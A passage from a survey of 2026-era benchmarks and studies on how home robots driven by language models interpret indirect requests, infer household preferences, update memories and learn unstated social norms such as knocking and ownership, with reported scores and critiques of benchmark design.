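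There are 750 scored episodes and 210 unscored ones that supply background. For example, a resident mentions on Tuesday what she likes to drink, and the robot should remember it on Thursday. The designers wrote the household episodes around 15 social skills, which include noticing that somebody is upset, knowing when a conversation is over and admitting that a task is impossible. The table shows the five skills closest to interpreting instructions, with pass rates averaged across six models, the best one from each provider.

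| Skill | Example | Expected response | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatics | Someone declines food with "Lunch is still keeping me full" | Take the food away | About 88% |
| Ambiguous instructions | "Take care of the dining table" | Ask whether to clear the dishes, move the documents too, or wipe the table | About 88% |
| Repair | Someone changes their mind just after the robot picks up their drink | Put the drink back | About 88% |
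| Memory and personalization | Margaret asks for her usual bowl, which is blue, while Arthur's is green | Bring the blue bowl | 87% |
| Theory of mind | Someone asks for an apple that another resident had thrown away | Explain that the apple is gone | 66% |

When an instruction is ambiguous, the robot can ask a question or try one option that is easy to undo. But it must ask before it throws anything away, changes a device setting or touches anything private. Weighing the consequences of handling a loose sheet of paper would lead to roughly the same policy. In the pragmatics episodes, however, the robot is expected to turn on the heating when someone says "It's arctic here", even though this changes a device setting. The designers decided in advance which remarks were clear enough to act on, but a robot in a real home would have to judge this for itself.

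Another language model plays the residents. It mostly chooses from reactions that the designers prepared, and the reactions it made up changed the result in 6 of 1,500 episodes. Wherever possible, a program scores the episode by checking what happened, such as whether Margaret is holding the blue bowl at the end. These checks alone decide 272 of the 450 household episodes. A language model judges most of the others, which depend on what the robot said. In a sample of 50, its judgments matched those of the majority of three human annotators 46 times.

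GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5% of all episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82.0%, while the much older GPT-4o passed 24.3%. The company also raised an open model's score from 26.8% to 52.9% by training it on social situations.

GPT-4o understood more than its score suggests. It often wrote a suitable reply but didn't use the command for speaking, so the residents heard nothing. The researchers also had the judge assess whether each robot at least attempted an appropriate response. Averaged over all episodes, GPT-4o did so about 53% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 89%.

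Of the five skills in the table, the six models were weakest at theory of mind, which means keeping track of what each person knows and believes. Their scores ranged from 26.7% to 86.7%. In about half of the failures by the stronger proprietary models, a resident was about to act on an outdated belief about where something was, and the robot didn't correct them in time. These models were much better at recalling facts, so the difficulty seems to lie in working out who had seen or heard what. This affects instructions because someone who doesn't know the apple is gone has no reason to say what to do if it isn't there.

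### How much the surrounding software contributes

A model needs software to turn its output into robot commands and to find relevant memories. The researchers behind *LUDIUS* measured the effect of this software by adding it in stages to GPT-5.6 Sol, on the three household weeks:

| Setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Minimal interface | 46.2% |
| Clearer, better organized tools | 67.0% |
| Searchable memory as well | 77.4% |
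| Better instructions and labeled faces as well | 79.5% |

The total gain of 33.3 points is far larger than the 7.5 points that separated GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra on the whole benchmark. Adding the tools produced the largest gain, because without them the model often failed to speak aloud or issue any command. Before the memory step, the model already received the full text of every earlier scene. The memory step replaced that text with a searchable list of extracted facts, which raised the score overall but lowered it slightly in the roommates' week.

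*TaskGround* found a similar effect with requests such as the remark about rain coming into the office. When GPT-5 was given a description of the entire house and had to write the robot's actions directly, it succeeded in 45.5% of the tasks in one simulated home where only the end result counted. Its success rate rose to 73.5% with a system that first selected the relevant objects, then inferred the goals, and added routine steps such as closing the dishwasher before starting it. Without this system, GPT-5 still met 77.9% of the individual conditions that the requests implied, so it often understood most of a request but failed the task by missing one part.

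*LUDIUS* also checked whether models were reading the household's rules or just relying on what they already knew about customs. It reversed the rules in 11 of the New Year episodes, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, for example. Seven models passed these episodes a total of 57 times under the original rules, and in 56 of those cases the same model also passed under the reversed rules. In the remaining case, the model ran out of calls because it kept searching its memory. This is good evidence that models follow unusual rules when given them in writing, but it doesn't test whether they can work out a rule that nobody has told them.

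### Remarks that depend on a picture

The 2026 benchmark *Read the Room, Read the Image* tests only whether a model understands a hint. Each of its 102 items has a generated picture of a social situation, a remark in English or Korean, and four possible interpretations. Gemini 3 chose the right one for 93% of the English items and 88% of the Korean ones. GPT-5.2 scored 82% and 78%.

Scores were much lower for the mildest hints, such as "The air feels stuffy." The average across all eight models, five of which were small open models, fell to 45% in English and 50% in Korean. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 averaged 70% in English and 75% in Korean. Models sometimes mistook a request for a plain description of the scene, and sometimes inferred a hidden meaning that the speaker hadn't intended. In Korean, they often missed the hint, partly because they lacked knowledge of the customs that made it a hint.

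The researchers also gave the models pictures that belonged to other items. Most scores fell, which the researchers take as evidence that the task requires the picture. But Gemini 3 still got 80% of the English items right with an unrelated picture, when guessing would have given 25%, so the wording of the remark and the answer options must often have been enough to find the right answer. A household robot has no list of four interpretations to choose from, so these scores probably overestimate how well the same models would do if they had to think of the interpretation themselves.

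### Finding something to warm the food

A robot may understand a remark and still fail to do anything useful about it. Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentionNav*, gave simulated robots requests such as "I need something to warm this food", without naming the object to find. The benchmark has 500 such needs in 176 scenes, each expressed in four styles, from formal to emotional. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and all three used the same software for detecting objects, planning routes and deciding when to stop. These are their combined results:

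| What the robot did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Identified the right kind of object | 48.3% |
| Came within 2 meters of it at some point | 68.7% |
| Stopped within 2 meters | 24.9% |
| Stopped within 1 meter | 12.0% |
| Stopped within 1 meter with the object in view | 5.5% |

The robots came near the right object more often than they identified it, so in at least a fifth of the episodes they got close without having identified it. They also often left again or failed to stop in time. Qian and colleagues attribute this largely to a stopping decision that relied on the current camera view instead of combining evidence from several views.

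To see how much of the failure came from misunderstanding, the researchers gave one model the name of the object. Its rate of stopping within 2 meters rose from 28.0% to 44.8%. Having to infer the object therefore accounted for about 17 percentage points of its failure rate, but the model failed in more than half of the episodes even with the name. Under the stricter requirement of 1 meter and a clear view, naming the object raised success only from 6.6% to 12.4%.

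Robots stopped within 2 meters in 28.7% of episodes when the request mentioned an activity, 19.2% when it described a condition in the room, and 18.5% when it described what the object does. Formal and casual wording gave similar averages. However, no model succeeded with all four wordings of the same need more than 9.6% of the time, so an owner couldn't rely on a paraphrase of a request that had worked.

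### Why the scores are so far apart

Benchmarks for software agents add to the spread. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested such agents on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements, and the best model fully succeeded in 48.3%. The best results from the five 2026 benchmarks vary widely:

| Benchmark | Best model | Can it ask the user? | What counts as success | Best score |
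|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Read the Room, Read the Image* (English) | Gemini 3 | No | Choosing the right option of four | 93% |
| *LUDIUS* | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Meeting every requirement | 83.5% |
| *TaskGround* (one home, end result only) | GPT-5 | No | Achieving every goal | 73.5% |
| Sirdeshmukh and Wetter | GPT-5.2-pro | No | Meeting every requirement | 48.3% |
| Qian and colleagues | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | No | Stopping within 2 meters | 25.7% |

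Some of the spread comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded every scenario that all their frontier test models passed, which guaranteed a low score. So the score of 48.3% doesn't show how often an agent would misread an ordinary request. GPT-5.2-pro still met 72.7% of the separate requirements on average.

*LUDIUS* gives each episode one appropriate outcome. This removes many of the cases in which people would disagree, which makes a high score possible. On Kwon and colleagues' surfaces, disagreement limited the score anyone could achieve. Accepting only one outcome can also penalize reasonable behavior. When the doorbell rang in one episode, the six strongest proprietary models all sent the robot to the door, but the expected response was to turn off Arthur's television so that he could answer it. *LUDIUS* acknowledges that its criteria simplify situations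 with several appropriate responses.

*LUDIUS* is also easier than a real household because the robot's mistakes don't carry over to later episodes. Before each episode, the model receives a record of the week in which the robot always behaved correctly, whatever it actually did. If it brought Margaret the green bowl by mistake on Monday, she won't have given up on asking by Thursday. The model also receives everyone's exact words, labeled by speaker, and the simulator handles the details of grasping and walking. In contrast, Qian and colleagues' robots had to search through rooms using camera images, with a limit of 30 steps.

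Several of the low scores come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. Claude Opus 4.6 had already raised the top score on Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* leaderboard to 53.2%. Of the benchmarks in the table, only *LUDIUS* tested a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and nobody has reported results for either of those two on the search task. A better model would probably identify the object more often, but it would still have trouble if the surrounding software kept moving the robot past the microwave.

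### How literal current planners still are

Current planners handle implied requests better than the robot waiter that thanked people for sharing an interesting fact. The best models usually recognize indirect requests, refusals and sarcasm when they have a clear view of the room and a reliable record of earlier conversations. Still, an average pass rate of about 88% means roughly one failure in eight, which would be noticeable in a home where people drop several hints a day. But some of those failures are mistakes in carrying out the response. Among the six strongest proprietary models, the judge found that the robot was attempting the wrong thing in just under half of failed episodes.

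Models now seem most likely to take a statement literally when it sounds complete and the clue to what is needed lies outside it. In one episode of *LUDIUS*, Arthur says he has his towel and is going to wash. He is holding the blue towel, which Margaret had said was for guests, and his own is gray. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 told him so. GPT-5.6 Sol responded only to what he had said, with "All right, Arthur."

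The same models also make the opposite mistake. In another episode, Arthur asked whether a box was within the robot's reach. Like the new owner curious about mugs, he only wanted an answer, but all six models said they could get the box and then set off to get it. The designers count this as claiming an ability that the robot lacks, but the models also seem to treat "can you" as a request. Every remark in *Read the Room, Read the Image* is an indirect request of some kind, so a model that treated all remarks as requests would not lose points there. To measure both mistakes, a benchmark would need pairs of episodes in which the same words are a hint in one and only a remark in the other.

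## Benchmarks of inferring habits from past behaviour

In *LUDIUS*, models followed unusual household rules that they had received in writing. Preference-based Planning, the benchmark in *Inferring the Unspoken*, tests whether they can work out such rules from what people do. Xu and colleagues built it around 290 preferences at three levels:

- 75 about a single action, such as how full to fill a glass
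- 135 about where things go and how to handle them, such as keeping tools on the lowest shelf
- 80 about the order of tasks, such as cleaning only after cooking

Each of the 5,000 test groups contains three recordings of household tasks in a simulator, without labels for the preferences they show. The model then gets a vague instruction in a new scene. In one example, the recordings show someone putting oranges, an apple, a banana and a strawberry on the bed, but a DVD and a pen on a table. The new scene has a grape, a pencil and a banana. The robot should put the grape and the banana on the bed, but Llama 3 8B, a small language model, put the pencil there too.

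### Finding the preference and planning with it

A robot that puts a banana in the wrong place may have failed to infer the preference, or it may have known the preference and planned badly. To separate these failures, Xu and colleagues varied how the model got the preference. The model planned directly from the recordings, from its own written statement of the preference, or from the true preference, which it was given. In a fourth condition, it had to think about the preference but write only the plan.

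The researchers scored each plan by its edit distance from a reference plan, which is the smallest number of additions, removals and replacements of actions that would turn one into the other. These are the average distances for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which worked from video, on placement and handling rules and on ordering rules:

| What the model did | Placement and handling | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Planned directly from the recordings | 8.72 | 24.51 |
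| Thought about the preference, wrote only the plan | 4.56 | 15.73 |
| Stated the preference, then planned | 4.28 | 12.57 |
| Planned from the true preference | 0.16 | 10.24 |

The reference plans averaged 15.8 actions for placement and handling and 35.9 for ordering. Stating the preference first roughly halved the error for both. Most of that gain came from reasoning about the preference rather than from writing it down.

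Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is identifying the preference. The placement results strongly support this, because the error almost disappeared when the model was given the true rule. The ordering results support it less well. The model named the right ordering preference only 52.1% of the time, but giving it the true preference reduced the error only from 12.57 to 10.24. Either the model plans long tasks badly even when it knows the order, or the measure counts some acceptable plans as wrong.

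Edit distance treats only one plan as correct. The benchmark ignores the order of interchangeable objects in placement tasks, but enforces a strict sequence in ordering tasks. Suppose a user wants the dishes washed before any cooking, and the reference plan handles a cup and then a plate, each time going to the dish, picking it up, going to the sink and washing it. A robot that washes the plate first has done what the user wanted, but its plan has an edit distance of 6.

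The measure also gives every action the same weight. An unnecessary walk across the room and back adds 2 to the distance, and so does going to the cupboard instead of the fridge and leaving the milk there.

The placement scores also overstate how much the models learned about individual users. GPT-5.5 correctly named 92.5% of placement and handling preferences when it read a log of every action instead of watching video, and 82.0% when it had no recordings. The prompt listed the possible preferences, and the instruction and scene must often have been enough to pick the right one. Ordering preferences are a better test of learning from behavior, because the log raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on them from 18.7% to 78.0%.

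Gemini's accuracy on ordering preferences was 68.2% when it was tested in the same room as the recordings, but 52.1% in a different room. It had apparently learned some habits in a way that was partly specific to the room.

### What a robot keeps from one day to the next

Xu and colleagues gave the model the recordings it needed, but a robot at home has to decide which recordings to keep and then find the right ones later.

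One approach is to ask the user and remember the answers. *Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Proactive Embodied Human–Agent Interaction* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes FAMER, a system that stores the goals a user has confirmed, traits it has inferred (such as a sweet tooth), and the locations of useful objects. A vision-language model uses these records to plan and checks them before asking another question.

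*From Strangers to Assistants* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, tested FAMER with simulated users who each wanted two or four of ten snacks but gave only hints, such as asking for something crunchy. FAMER served each user three times. It got the maximum score in nearly every episode, took fewer steps than three other systems, and needed less conversation than the only one of them that could talk to the user. Without its memory of object locations, it scored just as well but took more steps. Its score was already near the maximum in the first episode, so the score is better evidence that FAMER asks good questions than that it learns habits over time.

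*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) learns facts about particular objects, such as who owns a mug and what they drink from it. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. For each missing fact about the object in view, a language model gives one score from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the user is doing and another for usefulness to the robot. EgoAsk multiplies the scores and asks about the fact with the highest product, or asks nothing if every product is 0. If somebody is drinking from a cup, it might ask what they usually drink from it.

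EgoAsk stores the answers in a graph that links people, objects and facts. If someone says "I only use this cup for water," EgoAsk links that person, the cup and water, and records the word "only." When the person later asks for water, the system searches for a cup whose recorded owner and use fit the request. If the user explicitly corrects a fact, EgoAsk updates the record.

Hu and colleagues had 18 people tidy personal objects in a simulated home and teach the robot in three ways: choosing what to tell it, answering its questions afterward, and answering its questions while tidying. Both kinds of questioning made it easier for participants to know what the robot still had to learn. Answering during the task also reduced the effort of recalling the context, and 11 participants ranked this method first, although some found the questions disruptive. Overall workload didn't differ significantly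 between the methods. The study measured the burden of teaching, not how often the robot would later choose correctly.

A robot can also learn a routine by watching. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) divide a routine into phases, such as preparing a meal, eating and working. The robot's memory holds rules for each phase that link a cue to an action, and records which events start the next phase. About once a second, a vision-language model reads the whole memory along with recent camera images and decides whether to help. Each night, the model reviews the day's video and revises the memory.

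The researchers tested this on videos of one person who, on each of five days, ate cereal and then worked at a desk. The average delay before the system chose the right help fell from about 5 seconds to about 1. The system never correctly chose to bring the milk on the first day, but on the second it did so in 87% of the video frames where that was the right choice.

Dividing the routine into phases helped because the same cue can mean different things at different times. A version with a plain list of rules learned to bring milk when the person was holding a bowl, and kept choosing that action after the person had started eating. But the system with phases also came to act more often when no help was needed. It correctly did nothing in 90% of such frames on the first day, but in only 74% on the fifth.

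*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns users' preferences from their answers and corrections. It stores short notes about each user, such as a favorite drink, and retrieves the notes closest in meaning to the current instruction and scene. If it finds nothing relevant, it can ask the user. When the user answers or corrects a mistake, a language model updates the most similar note, or adds a new one if none is close enough. After learning from 40 simulated users, the agent succeeded in 70.5% of new tasks in homes and offices, compared with 32.3% for an agent without memory.

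### How many observations make a habit

Lee and colleagues' system can make a rule after seeing something once. For the nightly review, they instruct the model to err on the side of adding rules and refine them later. Xu and colleagues tested models with one, two, three and five recordings. More recordings generally helped, but by less each time, and five sometimes made one video model worse.

The number of observations a robot needs to infer a habit depends on how often people without the habit do the same thing. Suppose the prior probability that an owner has a certain habit is 0.2, and that people with the habit follow it 90% of the time. If people without the habit do the same thing half the time, as they might when leaving a mug on the left or right of the sink, one observation raises the probability to 0.31, three in a row raise it to 0.59, and five to 0.83. If people without the habit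 do it only 10% of the time, as with putting fruit on the bed, one observation raises the probability to 0.69 and two raise it to 0.95.

This calculation treats the observations as independent, but three mornings during a guest's visit may reveal little about the rest of the year. Xu and colleagues' recordings avoid this problem because a program chose the preferences and then generated actions to fit them. Three recordings of real people would probably contain more lapses and coincidences.

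### Temporary exceptions and returning routines

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has its planner store lasting preferences in the user's profile but keep temporary requests only in the current conversation. After each task, a language model reviews the dialogue for lasting facts that the planner missed. If the user changes or withdraws a preference, the system replaces or removes the old entry.

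This rule works when the user's words show how long a request should last. "I'm vegetarian" clearly applies to tomorrow's dinner, while "No milk for me" could apply to one breakfast or to all of them.

Behavior can be even harder to interpret when routines change. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates homes where a resident gets sick for ten days, recovers and later gets sick again. During the illness, some belongings move. A glass, for example, is more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand than in the kitchen. The robot has to find objects by searching up to three rooms, without being told about the illness.

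The simplest robot listed the rooms where it had seen each object and searched the most recent one first. The others used a language model with written notes, a full history of sightings, or both. The table shows how much their accuracy in choosing the first room fell at the start of each illness, for objects that changed rooms.

| What the robot kept | First illness | Second illness |
|---|---|---|
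| List of rooms, no language model | 59 points | 31 points |
| Full history | 47 points | 25 points |
| Full history and notes | 57 points | 29 points |
| Notes with conditions | 51 points | 48 points |
| Notes in a revised playbook | 66 points | 63 points |

Robots that kept old sightings lost about half as much accuracy during the second illness as during the first, while those with only notes hardly improved. When Wang and Srivastava deleted the sightings from the first illness, the simplest robot lost its entire advantage in the second. The results come from only three households, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

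In a separate run with ten households, the notes recorded where things went but not why. Of 426 notes that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness, none mentioned that anyone was sick. When the researchers told one system the cause, it correctly predicted where the resident's things would go, but in seven of eight runs a later nightly update removed the cause from the notes. Extracted facts improved scores in *LUDIUS*, where a resident may mention what she likes to drink, but a cause is harder to extract when nobody mentions it.

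A robot therefore doesn't have to decide immediately whether a change is permanent. It can act on the new pattern while keeping the evidence for the old one. The home robot that combined only its last six visits would adapt to an illness, but it might have forgotten where things went by the next illness.

### When a stored rule is wrong

Liang and colleagues tested what happens when preferences change for good. After the first test, they gave each simulated user new preferences, let the agents interact with the users again, and then ran a second test. These are the success rates in the home and office tasks:

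| What the agent could use | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory and questions | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Memory and corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Memory, questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% |

The agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Its notes appeared to settle what the user wanted, so it stopped asking and kept acting on old preferences. This kind of over-inference is hard for the robot to detect because the guess used to be right. In a similar test with online shopping, however, the question-only agent did better than the agent without memory, succeeding 56.0% of the time after the change compared with 27.0%.

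Liang and colleagues also show mathematically why corrections matter. If a user changes their favorite drink and then asks for it 100 times, an agent that never learns from corrections can be wrong every time, while one that updates its memory after the first correction is wrong once. But this assumes that the user objects and that the agent can tell the right answer from the objection. In Stiber and colleagues' experiment, some people were reluctant to report a robot's mistakes, so a home robot could keep following an old rule through many wrong deliveries.

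Lee and colleagues' system can also learn from video when nobody complains. They tested the system, with its memory of the cereal routine, on a routine in which the person took vitamins instead. On the first day, it was worse at predicting the right help than a model without memory. After one nightly update, it did about as well as a system that had learned only the new routine. Without updates, it stayed worse than the model without memory.

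However, watching can also reinforce a bad rule. When the person does a task that the robot has a rule for, the model is instructed in the nightly review to treat this as a sign that the robot's cue was too strict. The model then adds another cue, often an earlier one. An owner who fetches the milk because they prefer to do it themselves could teach the robot to bring it sooner. The instructions give priority to the owner's feedback, but the system has no way to ask for it.

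## Learning and following unstated social norms

Social norms differ from personal preferences because people expect each other to follow them. An owner who likes to fetch their own milk has a preference, and nobody minds if a visitor lets the robot bring it. A robot that learns only from what people do will struggle to distinguish norms from preferences.

### Open doors and knocking

Suppose Casey shares a house with Blake and two other people. Casey likes to keep Casey's bedroom door open during the day, and everyone in the house knocks before entering someone else's bedroom. If the robot shuts Casey's door, it gets a preference wrong and only Casey has a reason to mind, but entering Blake's room without knocking breaks a norm, and Casey may object as well as Blake.

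In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) count something as a norm only if enough people in a community both follow it and demand it of each other. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do, so this is only a widespread preference. Queueing for coffee is a norm because people also expect it of each other. By this test, Casey can give up the preference for open doors at any time but can't excuse the robot from knocking at Blake's. The preference could also mislead the robot about the norm, since an open door may look like permission to walk in.

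*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* explains why a robot can't learn norms just by watching what people commonly do. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm. Prohibitions are harder to learn, because people who obey them usually do nothing that a robot could observe. The robot may never see anyone walk into Blake's room uninvited or open the boiler cupboard, but only the first is prohibited. Nobody opens the cupboard because nobody needs to. People's reactions when somebody breaks a rule are better evidence.

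### Permissions that depend on the situation

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) measured how much norms vary with the setting. The researchers showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library and a jogging path, and asked them to list what people may, must or must not do there. They took the seven most common permitted actions for each of eight scenes, and only 5 of these 56 actions appeared in more than one scene. Another 360 people then judged lists of actions, and accepted 97.2% of the permitted actions that the first group had listed for the same scene but only 66.1% of those listed for other scenes.

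The researchers' model therefore ties every norm to a context:

[α, β] :: context ⇒ permitted(action)

"Forbidden" or "obligatory" can replace "permitted". The number α measures the evidence for the norm, and 1 − β measures the evidence against it. The gap between α and β shows how much the robot doesn't know, so a robot with no evidence starts at [0, 1]. These intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Williams and colleagues also applied to indirect requests.

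When someone gives a clear answer, the update amounts to a weighted average, where the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

new α = *p*₁ × old α + *p*₂ × answer

new β = *p*₁ × old β + *p*₂ × answer

Here *p*₁ is the weight of the earlier evidence and *p*₂ is the weight of the new answer. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.2, and the robot asks each of the four residents whether it may enter a bedroom without knocking if the door is open.

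| Answer | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.20 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.36 | 1 |
| No | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Yes | 0.43 | 0.84 |

The result leans toward permission, but the interval is still wide. Knocking costs very little, so the robot should keep doing it.

If the robot collected many more answers and they were evenly split, the interval would shrink to a narrow band near 0.5, indicating that people disagree and that asking more of them wouldn't resolve the disagreement. However, with fixed weights, the latest answers count most. The final interval would have been [0.49, 0.90] if the "no" had come first and [0.39, 0.80] if it had come last. Favoring recent answers helps when a household changes its rules, but it also gives extra influence to whoever the robot happens to ask last.

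The robot keeps a separate interval for closed doors, so answers about open doors don't affect its beliefs about closed ones. This stops it from applying a permission in a setting where the permission doesn't hold. But the robot also has to learn about each setting separately, whereas a person who had to knock at an open door would assume they had to knock at a closed one too.

Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on 30 people's answers about six actions in the library and six on the jogging path. Four actions, including running, appeared in both lists. The intervals narrowed toward the share of people who had accepted each action in each place. A separate average for each place, updated with each answer, could also have passed this test. The method received explicit answers, so it didn't have to infer norms from behavior. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) used the same kind of model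 on Pepper, a humanoid robot, which learned the norms of each new setting through active learning, meaning that it chose what to ask about.

### "Don't, that's Casey's!"

Ownership affects many household norms, and people often mention it only when somebody is about to ignore it. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, consider a robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" From this objection, the robot can learn that the mug belongs to Casey and that this is why it shouldn't pick the mug up.

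Their system separately stores the probability that each person owns each object, a list of what people have allowed or forbidden with particular objects, and general rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means the robot shouldn't throw away anything that belongs to somebody. By default, anything that no rule forbids is allowed. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.75 to a wallet being Alexis's and has no other possible owner on record, the probability that the rule forbids throwing it away is also 0.75. The robot then leaves the wallet alone only if 0.75 is above a threshold that the user has set. Because losing a wallet would be so bad, that threshold should be very low.

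The robot can also reason backwards from an objection to an owner, using Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot is about to throw away an empty jam jar, which it thinks has a 0.3 chance of belonging to Casey, the only possible owner. Someone tells it not to. What it learns depends on its other rules:

- If its only rule is the one about owned objects, nothing else could explain the objection, so the probability that Casey owns the jar rises to 1.
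- If it also has a rule against throwing away glass, and gives the jar a 0.5 chance of being glass, the probability that some rule forbids the action is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The probability of ownership rises to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46.
- If it is certain that the jar is glass, the glass rule fully explains the objection, and the probability stays at 0.3.

The first result is overconfident, because the person might have objected for a reason the robot has no rule for, such as the bin being full. Tan and colleagues partly address this by having the robot look for new rules to explain people's instructions when more than 10% of them conflict with its current rules. Otherwise, the robot keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

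To learn a rule from examples, the system starts with a blanket ban on an action and adds conditions until the ban covers few objects that people have allowed. In one demonstration, a person forbade a robot called Baxter to pick up several blocks that had owners and allowed it to pick up one that didn't. The robot concluded that it shouldn't pick up anything with an owner.

The system follows Grice in interpreting rules that people state directly. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may well mean the rule to apply only while they are using it, so the robot looks for exceptions in earlier examples. But it doesn't extend the rule to everyone's belongings, because a speaker who meant that would have said so.

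In simulations with 20 blocks and three possible owners, the learned rules were 99.5% accurate when the system had an instruction about every block and knew who owned what. With instructions for a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 58.3% for assuming everything is allowed. In another test, the system had to throw away every unowned block. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes, while a robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 15.

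In that test, the system was corrected immediately after every mistake and was also told the true owner whenever ownership mattered. If no correction came, the system counted its own judgment as right and learned from it. This is risky in a home, where people don't always report mistakes. Casey, for example, might be at work when the robot throws away the mug.

### When nobody mentions the norm

Both of these models learn norms from scratch, whereas a vision-language model has already learned from its training data that people knock on doors. *NormAct* tests whether such a model applies this knowledge without a reminder. Its 550 simulated scenes cover eleven everyday tasks, most of them in or around a home. In each scene, the robot can reach its goal either with or without breaking an unstated norm. The model acts as the robot's planner, choosing from a fixed list of actions based on the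 robot's view of the scene. It is scored only on these actions, not on how it describes the norm.

The planners were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. They followed the norm in 24.7% of trials without a hint, 43.9% with a broad hint such as "Please follow traffic rules", and 63.8% when given the specific rule. Without a hint, the most common outcome was reaching the goal while breaking the norm, which happened in 779 of 1,650 trials.

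In one task, which resembles the problem of Casey's open door, a friend asks the robot to help find a ball that is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. The robot can respect the norm by telling the friend where the ball is. The planners stayed out of the room and left the ball alone in 0.7% of trials without a hint, compared with 71.3% when they had the specific rule.

Without a hint, no planner in *NormAct* put a mop back after cleaning the floor or washed the dish after eating the bread. These norms apply after the robot has reached its stated goal. The planner itself decides when a task is finished, so it may simply have stopped too early.

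The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro three other kinds of help to find out what it was missing. The first was a human-written description of the relevant parts of the scene. The second was five general norms that a program retrieved from a collection of more than 150,000. The third was a hint that a small model generated from the scene.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached goal | Followed norm | Did both |
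|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Broad hint | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Scene description | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint from small model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The scene description worked almost as well as the rule itself, although the description didn't state the norm. Retrieved norms hardly helped. These results suggest that Gemini mostly knew the norms already but didn't notice the facts that made them relevant. However, nobody checked separately whether the retrieved norms suited the scenes, so a better search might have helped more.

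The scene descriptions also made the planner's task easier. The people who wrote them knew which norm each scene tested and selected the relevant facts. The description for the bedroom task even included an instruction to consider whether to enter. A robot in a home has to pick out the relevant detail, such as a half-open door, from hundreds of others.

The small model's hints are closer to something a household robot could use, since no human has to write them. The model named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. With its hints, Gemini both reached the goal and followed the norm in 94% of scenes that required it to give way to someone, but in only 16% of the bedroom scenes. The small model had identified the bedroom norm 94% of the time, so most of the bedroom failures must have come later, in planning or carrying out the task.

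### Arbitrary rules in an unfamiliar community

Some household norms can't be known in advance. A family may keep one chair for a grandparent or always carry dishes around the table in the same direction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, used 50 arbitrary norms to test whether models can learn such rules from other people's behavior and reactions. The rules fall into four families:

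- access, such as which door to leave by
- individual procedure, such as which way to walk around a room
- coordination, such as the shape of a queue
- allocation, such as which group may use which seats

The model controls a newcomer in a simple grid that represents a place such as a café or a clothing store. Five to nine scripted characters also move around, and at least one of them breaks the norm. When any character breaks it, a red cross appears on that character for one step. Over 200 learning steps, the newcomer updates a written guess at the norm. It then does new tasks with its final guess fixed. It succeeds only if it finishes the task without breaking the norm, and the shortest route always breaks it.

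| Newcomer | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The small difference between layouts suggests that the stronger models had learned something more general than a safe route through one room. The human figure uses the best performance on each of 25 norms, not an average, so it shows that people can learn these norms but not how often they do.

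The models learned mainly from being penalized themselves. Their statements improved most after their own violations, less after other characters' violations, and hardly at all after watching characters obey. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. Other characters broke this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but the model gave up the belief only after receiving a penalty itself. Human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

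A home robot that learned norms only by breaking them would have to walk in on each resident, or put something in the grandparent's chair, before it understood the rule. Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other characters' actions. This raised its success on new norms from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

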